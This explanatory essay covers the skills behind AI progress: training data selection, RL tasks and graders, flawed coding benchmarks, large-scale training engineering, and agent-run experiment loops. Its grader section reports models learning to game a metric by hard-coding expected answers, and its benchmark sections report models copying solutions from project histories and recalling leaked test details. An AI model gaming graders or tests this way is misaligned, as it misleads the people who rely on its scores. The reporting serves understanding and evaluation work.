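A web page reaches the builder as code, with menus and adverts around the text. Most public datasets used the extracted text that Common Crawl supplies. Extracting the text from the pages again with a better program gained almost four points, more than the best filter later added at the same model size. A builder who makes the wrong choice here gets a somewhat worse model without any crash, and needs a controlled comparison to find out why.

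The web contains many copies of the same pages, and a model that trains on a passage many times tends to memorise it. Someone has to decide how similar two passages must be before one is removed. This choice mattered little in Li's experiments, where two standard methods scored within 0.2 points of each other, so the team picked the one that scales better to very large collections.

Filtering mattered much more. Li and colleagues compared seven ways of choosing pages, and three did slightly worse than using no extra filter. The best was one of the simplest, a classifier based on words and pairs of words, which beat asking a language model whether each page would be helpful. The classifier is trained on about 200,000 examples of good text and as many ordinary pages, so a person has to decide what counts as good. Earlier builders had used Wikipedia, books and popular web pages. Li's team used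 instructions with their answers, plus highly rated posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things simply, and gained 3.5 points over the best conventional choice. They also found that people's ratings of quality were of limited use for picking out good training text, so skilled people helped more by designing the comparison than by reading the pages.

A strict filter leaves less text to train on. Li's final selection contains 3.8 trillion tokens, under 2% of the raw text. Meta trained Llama 3 8B, a model of similar size, on 15 trillion tokens, which would have meant repeating Li's selection about four times. At some point, a larger, less clean collection works better than more repetition. The best cut-off therefore depends on the length of the training run, and a builder who chooses it by testing small models may discard text that would improve a larger run.

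The best mixture depends on how good the web text already is and on what the builder wants the model to do. Replacing a third of the web text with Wikipedia, books, code and similar sources raised scores by 1.4 to 2.2 points for three weaker web datasets but lowered them for the best one. Li's team aimed for general language understanding, and models trained on their selection were weaker at mathematics and programming, so they added specialised text for their final model.

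Builders can also have a model write new text or rewrite old text. They still have to choose the subjects and format, and find a way to catch errors, which the model trained on this text would otherwise learn as facts. Laboratories use synthetic text widely, but there is little public evidence on how far it can extend a limited supply of good writing.

### How much better data is worth

*DataComp-LM* compares its dataset directly with a strong rival, described in *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024). The rival team used experiments to choose its own extraction, deduplication and filtering methods, and produced 15 trillion tokens of web text, with a subset of 1.3 trillion tokens from educational pages. Li's team trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on 0.28 trillion tokens from either the educational subset or its own selection. The model scored 37.3% on MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions,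 with the educational subset and 50.8% with Li's selection. It scored 38.3% with half as many tokens from Li's selection, and so half the compute, which is a compute-equivalent gain of about 2× over a dataset that other skilled people had built with care. Leaked test questions probably don't explain the gain, because the score did not fall when Li's team removed the overlaps it could detect.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites a gain of at most 3× from data selection and calls the estimate highly uncertain. Gundlach and colleagues ran no data experiments of their own, partly because a model's loss depends on the text used to measure it, which makes losses on different datasets hard to compare. They note that most older web datasets in Li's study differ in efficiency by at most a factor of three, while Li's team claims a gain of about 10× for its own selection. Gundlach and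 colleagues also suggest better data as one possible explanation for the 6.5-fold gap between their total and the older estimate of 22,000×.

In September 2026, Dwarkesh Patel and Han published a larger estimate in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Dwarkesh Podcast). They took one public model design and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained models with different combinations of design and dataset. The oldest dataset has about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newest draws on the whole web and uses a classifier trained to predict which text will improve a model. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of better data gave a 12.0× gain, and six years of better model designs gave 3.7×. On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for about two-thirds of the progress.

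The two gains overlap. Patel and Han measured a joint improvement of 1.57× a year, or about 15× over the six years, rather than the 44× that multiplying the gains would give. Their runs were also tiny, and Chinchilla used about 59,000 times as much compute as their largest budget. They expect clean data to matter less in large models, which can learn from poor text as well, and they point out that much research on model design is meant to make large runs possible. Their tests were mostly easy multiple-choice questions in English. Models trained on a dataset rich in patents, legal opinions and scientific papers did badly on these, but they might do well on a test for lawyers.

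So 12× is probably too high for a commercial model, while 3× may be too low for the newest datasets. With either figure, much of what researchers call algorithmic progress seems to come from better text. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, suggests that better data might even explain most of it. Improving data mostly takes practical skill, because few of the steps need a new idea but someone has to test each one.

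### Tasks with checkable answers

Reinforcement learning requires environments. Sequoia Capital's *Building the GitHub for RL Environments* defines an environment as a task, a harness that lets the model act, and a grading rubric. For a programming task, these could be a copy of a software project with a bug, a command line, and a grader, a program that tests the repaired code and returns a score. Training compares many attempts at the same task, 64 for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. If all 64 succeed or all 64 fail, the model learns nothing because there is no difference between them. Builders therefore need tasks the model solves only some of the time, and they need harder ones as it improves.

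Both laboratories and specialist startups build these tasks. Mathematics and programming came first because their answers are easiest to check. Epoch AI reports that office work, such as filing reports and editing spreadsheets, is now a major area of growth. People in the business told Epoch AI that the hard part is making more tasks without lowering quality, which means coordinating a growing number of task builders and checking their work. A summary by dcre in *Understanding Reinforcement Learning Environments* mentions that Anthropic might spend $1 billion.

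Running the tasks costs money too. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* assumes that each of the 64 attempts will soon run to 500,000 tokens, at $15 per million. A task would then use $480 of compute in one training run, or $2,400 if the laboratory uses it five times. Mechanize sells such tasks, so it has a reason to stress the cost of bad ones, and a laboratory may pay less than $15 to run its own model. But the argument holds at lower prices, because saving a few hundred dollars on a task makes little sense if a carelessly made task wastes more than that in compute.

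A poorly designed grader can waste compute and, worse, teach a model to cheat. Suppose the task is to write a program that sorts lists, and the grader tests it on three lists. A program that contains only the three expected answers gets the same full marks as one that sorts properly. Training then strengthens both approaches, and the stored answers may be easier to produce. Over thousands of tasks like this, the model learns to target what the grader checks instead of doing the work. This is called gaming the metric, and Epoch AI's interviewees consistently listed resistance to it as a key sign of quality. To prevent it, task builders have to study how models got their marks and revise the task repeatedly.

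### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

Good post-training can replace much of pretraining. OpenAI had used about 100 times more training compute with each numbered generation of GPT, but Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5 probably used less than GPT-4.5. The reason is a set of techniques from around September 2024 that train models to reason at length before answering. In Epoch AI's illustrative figures, OpenAI spent about $200 million on pretraining GPT-4.5 and $2 million on post-training it. With the new techniques, it could match that performance with $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training, reducing the total from $202 million to $22 million.

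OpenAI could in principle have applied these techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks the company lacked the post-training data, the time and the compute for experiments while Anthropic's models were ahead at programming. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch AI analyst Josh You says he believes OpenAI found GPT-4.5 worse at programming than one of Anthropic's smaller models and saw this as a disaster. A laboratory with plenty of chips can still fall behind if it lacks good tasks and knowledge of how to train on them.

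None of this made development as a whole cheaper. Based on press reports of OpenAI's projections, Epoch AI estimates that the company spent roughly $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024 and $9 billion in 2025. GPT-5's final training run was probably smaller than GPT-4.5's, but the experiments behind it needed more compute. Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5, once OpenAI had learned to apply the new methods to larger models.

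### Tests with wrong answers

All these comparisons depend on test scores, so a bad test can mislead a builder about any of them. SWE-bench Verified, for years a standard test of programming ability, shows how hard it is to make a good test. Each problem gives the model a real bug report from a public software project, and hidden tests check whether its fix works. In 2024, OpenAI tried to clean up the original SWE-bench by having three experts independently review each of 1,699 problems, and kept 500 of them.

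Many of those 500 still had serious faults. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that one of its models could not solve reliably. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found material faults in at least 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that the description didn't mention. One set of tests required a function called get_annotation, so a correct repair that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for work beyond what the description covered. One description covered a single bug, but its tests required repairs to three.

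About 82 of the 500 problems are flawed. A model that solved every sound problem and none of the flawed ones would score about 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%. Much of the remaining improvement could therefore come only from guessing or remembering unstated requirements. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems the company considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning on one of them, the model recalled a detail from the software's release notes that the problem description had left out. All the leading models OpenAI tested could reproduce parts of some problems or solutions from memory.

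OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. On its 731 public tasks, the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, so a model that solved only the sound ones would score about 70%. Some of the gap between 70% and 80.3% may come from tasks whose checks are too lenient. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the ranking service Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

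The people who made these mistakes were competent and careful. Software developers wrote the original tests to check one change, often after long discussions with colleagues, and never meant them to grade every possible solution. Anyone adapting the tests to grade solutions fairly has to anticipate correct solutions that nobody has written yet and wrong ones that might pass.

### Is measurement now the scarce skill?

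Shunyu Yao, then a researcher at OpenAI, argued in *The Second Half* (2025) that this kind of work is now more important than inventing methods. In what he calls the first half of AI, methods brought researchers more fame than tests did, because they were harder to invent and one good method could help with many tasks. The paper that introduced the transformer has more than 160,000 citations, while the report on the translation test it used has about 1,300. Yao thinks that large-scale pretraining combined with reasoning is now a standard recipe for improving almost any score. A researcher's clever method might raise performance on one task by 5%, he writes, while OpenAI's next general model might raise it by 30% without being designed for that task. If so, the scarce skill is deciding what models should be able to do and how to measure it.

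He also thinks many tests measure the wrong thing. In these tests the model usually works alone, although a real customer service agent keeps talking to the customer. The tests also treat tasks as independent, although a real programmer gets better at a project by working on it. Making the exams harder does not change either assumption. Yao suspects that these assumptions explain why models can win mathematics medals without having much effect on the economy.

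The SWE-bench audits support Yao's point that measurement is difficult. So does Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), which argues that test makers can no longer combine text-only questions, easy grading, short tasks and human experts who still beat the models. But Yao makes the recipe sound more settled than it was. SemiAnalysis' *RL environments and RL for science* claims that OpenAI built its main models on the same pretrained base for 18 months and only later fixed its pretraining problems. If so, even the company Yao worked for had trouble with the standard part of the recipe. A new test also can improve a model only if somebody can turn it into training tasks with sound graders.

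### What models now do themselves

Models already do most of the sorting of training text. Nobody could read trillions of tokens, and small classifiers choose better text than human raters do. Data experiments also look fairly easy to automate. In Li's study, datasets ranked in much the same order when tested with models that took 26 chip-hours to train as with models that took 3,700 (the correlation was 0.84). The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, whom Patel and Han cite, thinks automated researchers could test many data improvements by training on different data and comparing the results. People would still have to choose the tests, and the classifier experiment shows that the choice of text depends heavily on which examples somebody labels as good.

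There is less evidence about whether models can write the tasks. MBI Deep Dives' *Rethinking the Data Moat* describes a disagreement between Patel, who appears to credit much of the recent progress to data from human experts, and Greenblatt, who thinks environments improved mainly because laboratories learned what to build. If Greenblatt is right, agents could take over more of the work once laboratories know what to build. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) likewise predicts that the need for data will slow AI progress but not stop it.

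The SWE-bench Pro audit gives the clearest comparison of agents and people at checking tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. OpenAI then had agents investigate each one by running the tests and reading the code, with a researcher making the final judgement. Separately, five software engineers reviewed each task. The agents and researcher judged 200 tasks broken, while the engineers judged 249 broken. Neither group examined the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so both counts could be too low. The largest disagreement was over tests that let incomplete work pass. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, against 4.1% for the agents and researcher. A laboratory that used agents and a researcher to vet its training tasks this way could miss more than half of the lenient tests, which are the most likely to teach a model to game its score.

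## Running the hardware fast and keeping a long run on course

Once the design is settled and the data is ready, a builder still has to train the model. For a large model, training takes roughly 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ operations on thousands of chips over weeks or months. The transformer's arithmetic is simple enough for a short program on one chip. Most of the difficulty comes from fitting the model into memory, moving numbers between chips, and recovering when something breaks.

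### Splitting a model over thousands of chips

A parameter takes up far more memory during training than afterwards. In a common arrangement, the chips store a 16-bit copy for fast arithmetic, a more precise 32-bit copy, the latest correction, and two running averages for the optimiser, about 16 bytes in total. The largest version of Llama 3, which Meta described in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), has 405 billion parameters. At 16 bytes each, they need about 6.5 trillion bytes before any text is processed, which would fill 81 of the 80-gigabyte Nvidia H100 chips Meta used.

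Engineers therefore divide the work, usually in several ways at once.

| Split | What each chip holds | What it has to exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Data | A copy of the model, or a share of one, and its own portion of the text | Corrections to the parameters, at every step |
| Tensor | A piece of each large table of numbers | Partial results, within every layer |
| Pipeline | A few whole layers | The output of its last layer |
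| Expert | Some of the small networks in each layer | The tokens those networks process |

A pipeline split leaves chips idle, because the second group of layers can't start until the first has processed some text. Engineers shorten the wait by cutting each batch into small portions that follow one another through the layers. In Meta's schedule, the ratio of idle time to working time is:

(P − 1) / (V × M)

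P is the number of chip groups in the line, V the number of separate blocks of layers each group handles, and M the number of portions. With four groups, two blocks per group and ten portions, the ratio is 3/20, or 15%. More portions would reduce it, but the amount of text in one step limits their number. The first group also has to convert tokens into lists of numbers, and the last has to make the final predictions, so Meta's engineers balanced the load by taking one layer away from each.

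An expert split applies to mixture-of-experts models, which have many small networks, called experts, in each layer and use only a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-V3, a model from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token. The chosen experts are often on other chips, so each token's numbers have to travel there and back. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), this traffic takes about as long as the calculation. DeepSeek's engineers scheduled the work so that the chips send the numbers for one portion of text while calculating with another. They also limited each token to experts on at most four servers.

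The wiring determines which split goes where. In DeepSeek's cluster, links inside a server were 3.2 times as fast as links between servers. Meta kept the tensor split, which needs the fastest links, inside single servers and let the data split use the slower network, since chips can send and fetch those numbers in the background. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), assigning servers at random on a 512-chip cluster can make a job two to three times slower.

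### Utilisation and what it is worth

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak calculating speed that a training run puts to use. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) gives the usual definition:

utilisation = (tokens per second × FLOP per token) / peak FLOP per second

The calculation starts from the amount of text processed because a chip waiting for data from memory can still register as busy. The table gives values for three large runs. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports the figure for MegaScale, the training system of TikTok's owner ByteDance. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes Beam, the first open model from the AI company Reflection.

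| Run | Chips | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| MegaScale, 175 billion parameters | 12,288 | 55.2% |
| Llama 3, 405 billion parameters | about 8,000 | 43% |
| Llama 3, 405 billion parameters | about 16,000 | 41% |
| Beam, 501 billion parameters, 23 billion active | 6,144 | 21% steady, 18% on average |

These figures can't be used to rank the engineering teams. Beam is a mixture-of-experts model, which has to move more data for each calculation, and it ran on newer chips with a much higher peak speed. Teams also count calculations differently. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) describes a model whose reported utilisation rose from 26% to 33%, apparently because engineers began counting calculations that the chips repeated to save memory.

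Small improvements in utilisation are worth a lot in a large run. Suppose a run takes 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP on chips with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. At 40% utilisation, it needs:

5 × 10²⁶ / (0.40 × 10¹⁵ × 3,600) ≈ 347 million chip-hours

At 45%, it needs about 309 million chip-hours. The improvement saves about 39 million chip-hours, or about $77 million at an assumed price of $2 an hour. On a run a thousand times smaller, the same improvement saves about $77,000, which might not cover the pay of the engineer who made it.

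The compute-equivalent gain is 1.125× in both cases. Unlike the built-in knowledge Sutton criticised, this kind of skill becomes worth more money as compute grows. However, a builder at 40% utilisation can gain at most 2.5× by raising it, and each further step is worth less. Going from 45% to 50% would save $62 million. This limit applies to one number format at a time. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) notes that a run using 4-bit numbers can exceed 100% of a chip's 16-bit peak.

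Reflection's engineers made an improvement of this size by replacing one kernel, a small program that carries out one operation on a chip. They found that it was occupying so much of the chip that the programs for exchanging data had to wait. Switching to a different kernel for the same operation cut the time for each training step by 10%, which saves about 300,000 chip-hours on a run of Beam's size.

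### FlashAttention

The best-known optimisation for transformers increases the amount of arithmetic they do. In every layer, a transformer computes attention scores in several separate calculations called heads. For a passage of 1,024 tokens, each head produces a table of about a million scores.

The A100, a common training chip in 2022, had 40 to 80 gigabytes of main memory and could read or write it at 1.5 to 2 terabytes per second. It also had about 20 megabytes of memory, around ten times as fast, beside its processing units. Standard programs wrote the whole table of scores to main memory, read it back to convert the scores into weights, wrote the weights, and read them again to mix the tokens' information. The chip spent most of its time waiting for these transfers.

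Many researchers had tried to speed up attention by approximating it with less arithmetic, but the results often ran no faster. *FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) kept the calculation exact and reduced the memory traffic instead. It works on blocks small enough to fit in the fast memory. It calculates the scores for one block, uses them at once and discards them, so it never stores the whole table of scores.

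Each weight is the exponential of its score divided by the sum of the exponentials of all the scores in its row, including those in blocks the program hasn't read yet. The program therefore keeps the largest score so far and a running sum of exponentials measured relative to it. Suppose a row has scores 1 and 2 in the first block and 4 in the second. After the first block, the largest score is 2 and the sum is e⁻¹ + e⁰ = 1.368. When the program reads the 4, it multiplies the old sum by e²⁻⁴ = 0.135 and adds 1, which gives 1.185, the same result as processing all three scores together. It corrects its partial output the same way.

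Training also needs the weights again on the way back through the layers. FlashAttention recalculates them there because that takes less time than fetching them from main memory. Dao and colleagues measured the effect on a medium-sized GPT-2:

| | Standard attention | FlashAttention |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (billion operations) | 66.6 | 75.2 |
| Main-memory traffic (gigabytes) | 40.3 | 4.4 |
| Time (milliseconds) | 41.7 | 7.3 |

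The program does 13% more arithmetic than the standard version but runs 5.7 times as fast. At 1.5 terabytes per second, the standard version's memory traffic alone would take about 27 milliseconds. Dao and colleagues trained GPT-2 from start to finish up to three times faster than two widely used programs did.

Working in blocks and recalculating were both existing techniques. The skill lay in recognising which bottleneck mattered and working out the details. The team had to write code directly for the chip because the usual tools gave too little control over memory. They published the code, so later builders got most of the benefit without needing the same skill.

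### Training with eight-bit numbers

US export rules kept Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's best chips. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections, while Meta had eight times as many full H100s for Llama 3. DeepSeek therefore had a strong reason to get more out of each chip, and one way to do that is to use shorter numbers. Most builders trained with 16-bit numbers. Numbers with 8 bits take half the memory and in theory double the speed of the main multiplications, but they can represent only 256 values, so rounding errors can ruin the training.

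The first problem was outliers, entries far larger than the rest of their table. Before converting a table to 8 bits, a program normally scales it so that the largest entry just fits. An outlier therefore makes the other entries so small that they lose most of their accuracy. DeepSeek's engineers gave each small group of numbers its own scale, so an outlier affected only the numbers in its group. They grouped the values passing through the model in strips of 128 and the parameters in squares of 128 by 128. When they tried squares for both, training became unstable.

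The second problem was the H800 chip's limited accuracy. Multiplying two tables means adding up thousands of products, and the chip kept only about 14 bits of accuracy in these sums. In a test with sums of 4,096 products, the error reached nearly 2%. DeepSeek's kernels therefore moved the partial sums to a different part of the chip after every 128 products and added them there with 32-bit accuracy. Moving them took time, but the chip could work on another multiplication meanwhile.

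The engineers also left the most sensitive parts in longer formats, including attention and the step that chooses the experts. To check the method, they trained two smaller models on about a trillion tokens each. The loss stayed within 0.25% of the loss from 16-bit training, about as much as two otherwise identical runs might differ by chance. According to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), Nvidia's software had supported 8-bit training for some time, but no open large model had used it before V3. DeepSeek did the work needed to make it reliable at that size.

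### What DeepSeek-V3 cost

The report puts the cost of training V3 at $5.576 million, which many commentators took for the cost of developing the model. The arithmetic is correct. DeepSeek used 180,000 chip-hours per trillion tokens, so training on 14.8 trillion tokens took 2.664 million chip-hours. Extending the model to longer texts took another 119,000, and post-training took 5,000. At $2 per chip-hour, the total of 2.788 million costs $5.576 million.

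That price is based on an assumed rental rate for the chips, and the report states that it leaves out earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. It doesn't cover salaries either. One of the omitted experiments, the larger of the two 8-bit trials, used a model like DeepSeek-V2, with about 21 billion active parameters. If that model needed as many chip-hours per parameter and token as V3, training it once in each format would take roughly 200,000 chip-hours, or 7% of the reported total, to check a single design decision. Post-training looks cheap at $10,000, partly because V3 learned to reason from the outputs of another DeepSeek model, R1, whose training isn't in the total. The $5.6 million is roughly what a second team would pay for chips if it already knew what to do.

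DeepSeek's final run for V3 was efficient. By the rule C ≈ 6ND, counting only active parameters as N, pretraining took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for both V3 and Beam. DeepSeek needed 2.7 million chip-hours. Reflection needed about 3.0 million, excluding 1.7 days when it used the cluster for other purposes, and its chips had more than twice the peak 16-bit speed of an H800. Skill explains only part of the difference, because Reflection also trained mainly in 16 bits, on new hardware, and its model had fewer active parameters to keep the chips busy. Still, the comparison shows that counting chips can be a misleading way to measure a builder's resources.

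### When hardware fails

In ordinary large-scale training, all the chips work in step, so the failure of one stops the rest. Engineers therefore save checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters and everything else needed to continue the run. One of Beam's checkpoints took up 7.7 terabytes. After a failure, the job restarts from the last checkpoint and repeats the lost work, which on average amounts to half the interval between checkpoints. Saving more often reduces the loss but puts more load on storage and can slow training.

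Over 54 days of training Llama 3, Meta counted 466 interruptions. It had planned 47 of these, mostly for maintenance or changes to settings. The other 419 came about once every three hours. Faulty graphics chips caused 148 of them, chip memory 72, software bugs 54, and network switches and cables 35. Most failures were obvious because the job crashed or stopped making progress. Software detected them and restarted the job, and people had to do significant manual work only three times. Training was productive for more than 90% of the time.

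Slow chips are harder to find than dead ones, because a single slow chip can hold up thousands of others while everything appears to work. Meta's engineers wrote tools that picked out the exchanges of data most likely to be causing the slowdown, and they usually found the slow chip after checking a few. They also noticed that training speed varied by 1% to 2% over the day because midday heat slowed the chips.

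A restart can waste much more time than the lost steps account for. Reflection's job recovered 103 times during Beam's pretraining. It typically resumed within ten minutes, but then took another 34 minutes to get back to 90% of its normal speed. In 19 cases it crashed again before reaching full speed. For the first four-fifths of the training steps, only 73% of the time was productive. Engineers then relaunched the job with the fixes they had collected, such as better alert thresholds, a different checkpoint frequency and more reliable detection of bad hardware, and the share rose to 92%. This made the cluster 26% more productive, a bigger gain than raising utilisation from 40% to 45%.

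At larger scale, the usual method loses much of the training time to failures. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta's attempt to go from about 32,000 chips to 100,000. At 32,000, training was productive 95% to 97% of the time. At 100,000, Meta expected a failure every 18 minutes, and a restart took about 10 minutes, leaving 8 productive minutes out of 18, or 44%. Connecting the chips to one another took 17 seconds with 16,000 chips but about 200 seconds with 98,000.

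Meta kept the rest of the run going when a chip failed, instead of restarting everything. The cluster holds several copies of the model, each spread over thousands of chips, and a failed chip takes only its own copy offline. Once repaired, that copy fetches the current parameters from neighbouring copies, contributes nothing for one step and then rejoins. Productive time rose to 80%, equivalent to having 1.8 times as many chips. The evidence on the finished model's quality is weaker, because the team tested the effect with only 256 chips and extrapolated from there.

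### When the loss jumps

Sometimes the hardware works but the model stops learning. The loss, which normally falls slowly, jumps up and may not come back down. OPT-175B, which Meta trained on 992 chips around the end of 2021, is the best-documented early case because Meta published the engineers' logbook. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) counts more than 40 interruptions in two weeks of the run. Hardware failures alone led to at least 35 manual restarts over about two months, whereas Llama 3, which Meta trained on 16 times as many chips, needed three serious manual interventions.

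The engineers on duty noticed the jumps by watching the loss curve. They usually returned to an earlier checkpoint and restarted with a lower learning rate. They learned to pick a checkpoint where the model's internal values were already shrinking, because a restart from a bad moment would fail again. They also tightened the limit on how far one step could move the parameters. At one point they switched to a simpler optimiser, saw progress stall, and switched back. These fixes did not address the underlying cause, and nobody could be sure in advance which would work.

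Later builders had less trouble with established methods. Meta saw few jumps in the loss with Llama 3 and never had to intervene, and DeepSeek never had to return to an earlier checkpoint with V3. The problem came back when the Chinese company Moonshot AI used the Muon optimiser for Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model. In trials with Muon, attention scores kept growing. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) describes the scores as growing steadily, often nearly linearly, until attention concentrates too heavily on a few tokens and the corrections to the parameters suddenly become very large. Engineers who track only the loss may therefore miss the earlier growth in attention scores.

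Moonshot's remedy, QK-Clip, acts before the loss jumps. After each step, the program checks the largest attention score in each head and, if it exceeds 100, shrinks the parameters that produced it. A score comes from multiplying two lists of numbers, the query and the key, so if the largest score is 400, halving both lists brings it down to 100. Moonshot reported training Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens with no jumps in the loss.

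Copying the remedy wasn't straightforward. *Motif 3* (2026) describes another large model, which used a kind of attention in which several heads share the same keys. In early experiments, clipping one head after another shrank the shared key parameters faster than training could restore them, so they drifted towards zero. The developers had to change how they divided the shrinking between queries and keys. They also needed the largest score in each head, but FlashAttention discards the scores after using them. It already tracks the largest score in each row, so the developers altered the program to output that value.

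The threshold of 100 isn't a general limit either. *MUON-RT Reusing the Teacher's Trajectory for Momentum-Free Muon for LLM Self-Distillation* (2026) reports scores of about 4,800 in an ordinary 7-billion-parameter model that stayed almost unchanged through further training with Muon. Someone still has to find out whether a large score signals danger in a particular model.

### Errors that raise no alarm

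The worst faults produce wrong numbers without stopping the run. Salpekar and colleagues list 37 interruptions from numerical errors on Meta's cluster of 32,000 chips, about 5% of all interruptions. Some errors showed up as impossible numbers, others as poor results when the model was tested. Engineers traced all 37 to seven servers, but each investigation took between several hours and several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of two trillion had jumped by more than ten million. The engineers identified the server that held those parameters and confirmed the fault with diagnostic tools. They then wrote a program that repeats the same training steps on a server, with every source of randomness removed, and checks whether the results differ.

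Software can do the same kind of damage. In a recorded discussion of GPT-4.5's pretraining, published in April 2025, OpenAI staff described several problems during the run that seemed to have separate causes. The team voted on the most likely cause, and the correct answer came last. It was a bug in the summing function of PyTorch, the public library most AI developers use. The function occasionally read the wrong part of memory, but only with certain data, so the crashes were rare and easy to dismiss. An engineer eventually found the bug by reading through the code, and fixing it made all the other problems disappear. Millions of people had used the library without exposing the bug, but a run of this size repeats each operation so often that it hits rare cases too.

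Builders try to catch such errors before the main run. Meta's engineers trained the same model with different ways of splitting it over the chips and compared the losses, which should have matched. The differences led them to several numerical faults. Reflection compares each new kernel with a slow, simple version of the same operation and checks that switching to it doesn't affect the loss in models of several sizes. These tests take little compute compared with a spoiled run, but somebody has to know what should match and how much difference to tolerate.

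### What becomes routine

Developers can now download much of the code that specialists once had to write. Reflection started its training program from Megatron-LM, Nvidia's public code for splitting models across GPUs, and took its attention kernel from the latest version of FlashAttention. Automatic recovery has also become standard at large companies. During Beam's reinforcement learning, 89 of 99 recorded failures needed no human help.

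Smaller builders don't automatically get all of this. The team that trained Salamandra, a family of models with up to 40 billion parameters, used Nvidia's public NeMo framework, but the *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) says someone had to resubmit the job by hand after every error. Public code handled the calculation but didn't run the team's particular cluster, and even Reflection wrote its own scheduler, checkpoint system and monitoring.

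Engineers have to redo some of their work for new chips. FlashAttention's speed depends on the amount of fast memory, which varies between chip generations, and *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) notes that the 8-bit speedups in FlashAttention's third version don't work on older chips. When Reflection moved to Nvidia's newest chips, it found that the fourth version gave wrong results for the attention head size planned for its model. It changed the model's architecture by halving that size, and kept the change after finding no loss of quality. Reflection's recoveries were also about 1.6 times as frequent per chip as Llama 3's interruptions, though the two companies may count differently.

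Some of this skill ends up built into the hardware. Nvidia's generation of chips after the H800 has built-in support for giving small groups of numbers their own scale, which DeepSeek had to program itself. DeepSeek also published its 8-bit multiplication code. A builder who wants 8-bit training can now get much of it ready-made. Engineers at the leading companies have moved on to 4-bit numbers, where the rounding errors are larger. Writing new kernels is also among the easier jobs to give to AI agents, because a program can measure a kernel's speed and accuracy.

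Growth in scale is harder to prepare for, because some problems appear only when a company runs more chips than it has before. Meta's restart method worked well at 32,000 chips but would have wasted more than half the capacity of a cluster three times that size. Engineers also keep changing the software while models are training. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) records 9,582 deliberate restarts in three months across the company's training jobs, mostly to make the code faster or try new settings. These made up nearly a fifth of all recorded interruptions. A team can leave most of this work to others if it trains a model of last year's size on last year's chips, but training the largest model on the newest chips still means doing much of it again.

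## Handing measurable tasks to AI agents

When a program can score the results, as it can for a kernel's speed or a model's loss, an AI agent can work for days, trying changes and measuring the effect of each. In 2026, agents used this method to improve code that skilled people had already tuned. The reported gains range from 2% to 52-fold, and much of that difference comes from how good the code was to begin with.

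### The experiment loop

The simplest arrangement is the automated experiment loop, in which an agent repeatedly changes code, runs it, reads a score and keeps or discards the change. Andrej Karpathy published a popular version, called autoresearch, in March 2026. It works as follows:

1. A program trains a small language model with the current code and scores it on text kept out of training.
2. The agent reads the code and the earlier results and chooses a change.
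3. The agent edits the training file, the only file it may change.
4. The program trains a new model from scratch for five minutes.
5. A separate program, which the agent may not touch, calculates the new model's score.
6. If the score beats the best so far, the edited file becomes the new starting point. Otherwise the agent restores the old one. It then returns to step 2.

The training file has about 630 lines and covers the architecture, the optimiser and the training settings. The score is in bits per byte:

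bits per byte = total loss on the test text / (ln 2 × number of bytes in the text)

Programs usually calculate the loss with natural logarithms, and dividing by ln 2 (about 0.693) converts it to bits. If the loss averages 3.2 per token and a token averages 4.5 bytes, the score is 3.2 / (0.693 × 4.5), or about 1.03 bits per byte. Loss per token would be a poor score because the agent may change the vocabulary. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so they raise the loss per token even if the model predicts the whole text equally well.

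With a five-minute limit, better learning and faster code both improve the same score, since faster code gets through more text in that time. But the limit also makes the best settings depend on the chip.

Before the loop can start, a person must supply a working training program, the data, and a score that is quick to calculate and reflects what they want. They also write instructions in plain English about what to try, what to leave alone and when to stop. Karpathy's announcement, which Garry's List quotes, suggests comparing how much progress different instructions produce. Most of the judgement goes into this preparation. If the test text is unrepresentative, the agent will work on improving the wrong thing in every trial.

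### What autoresearch found

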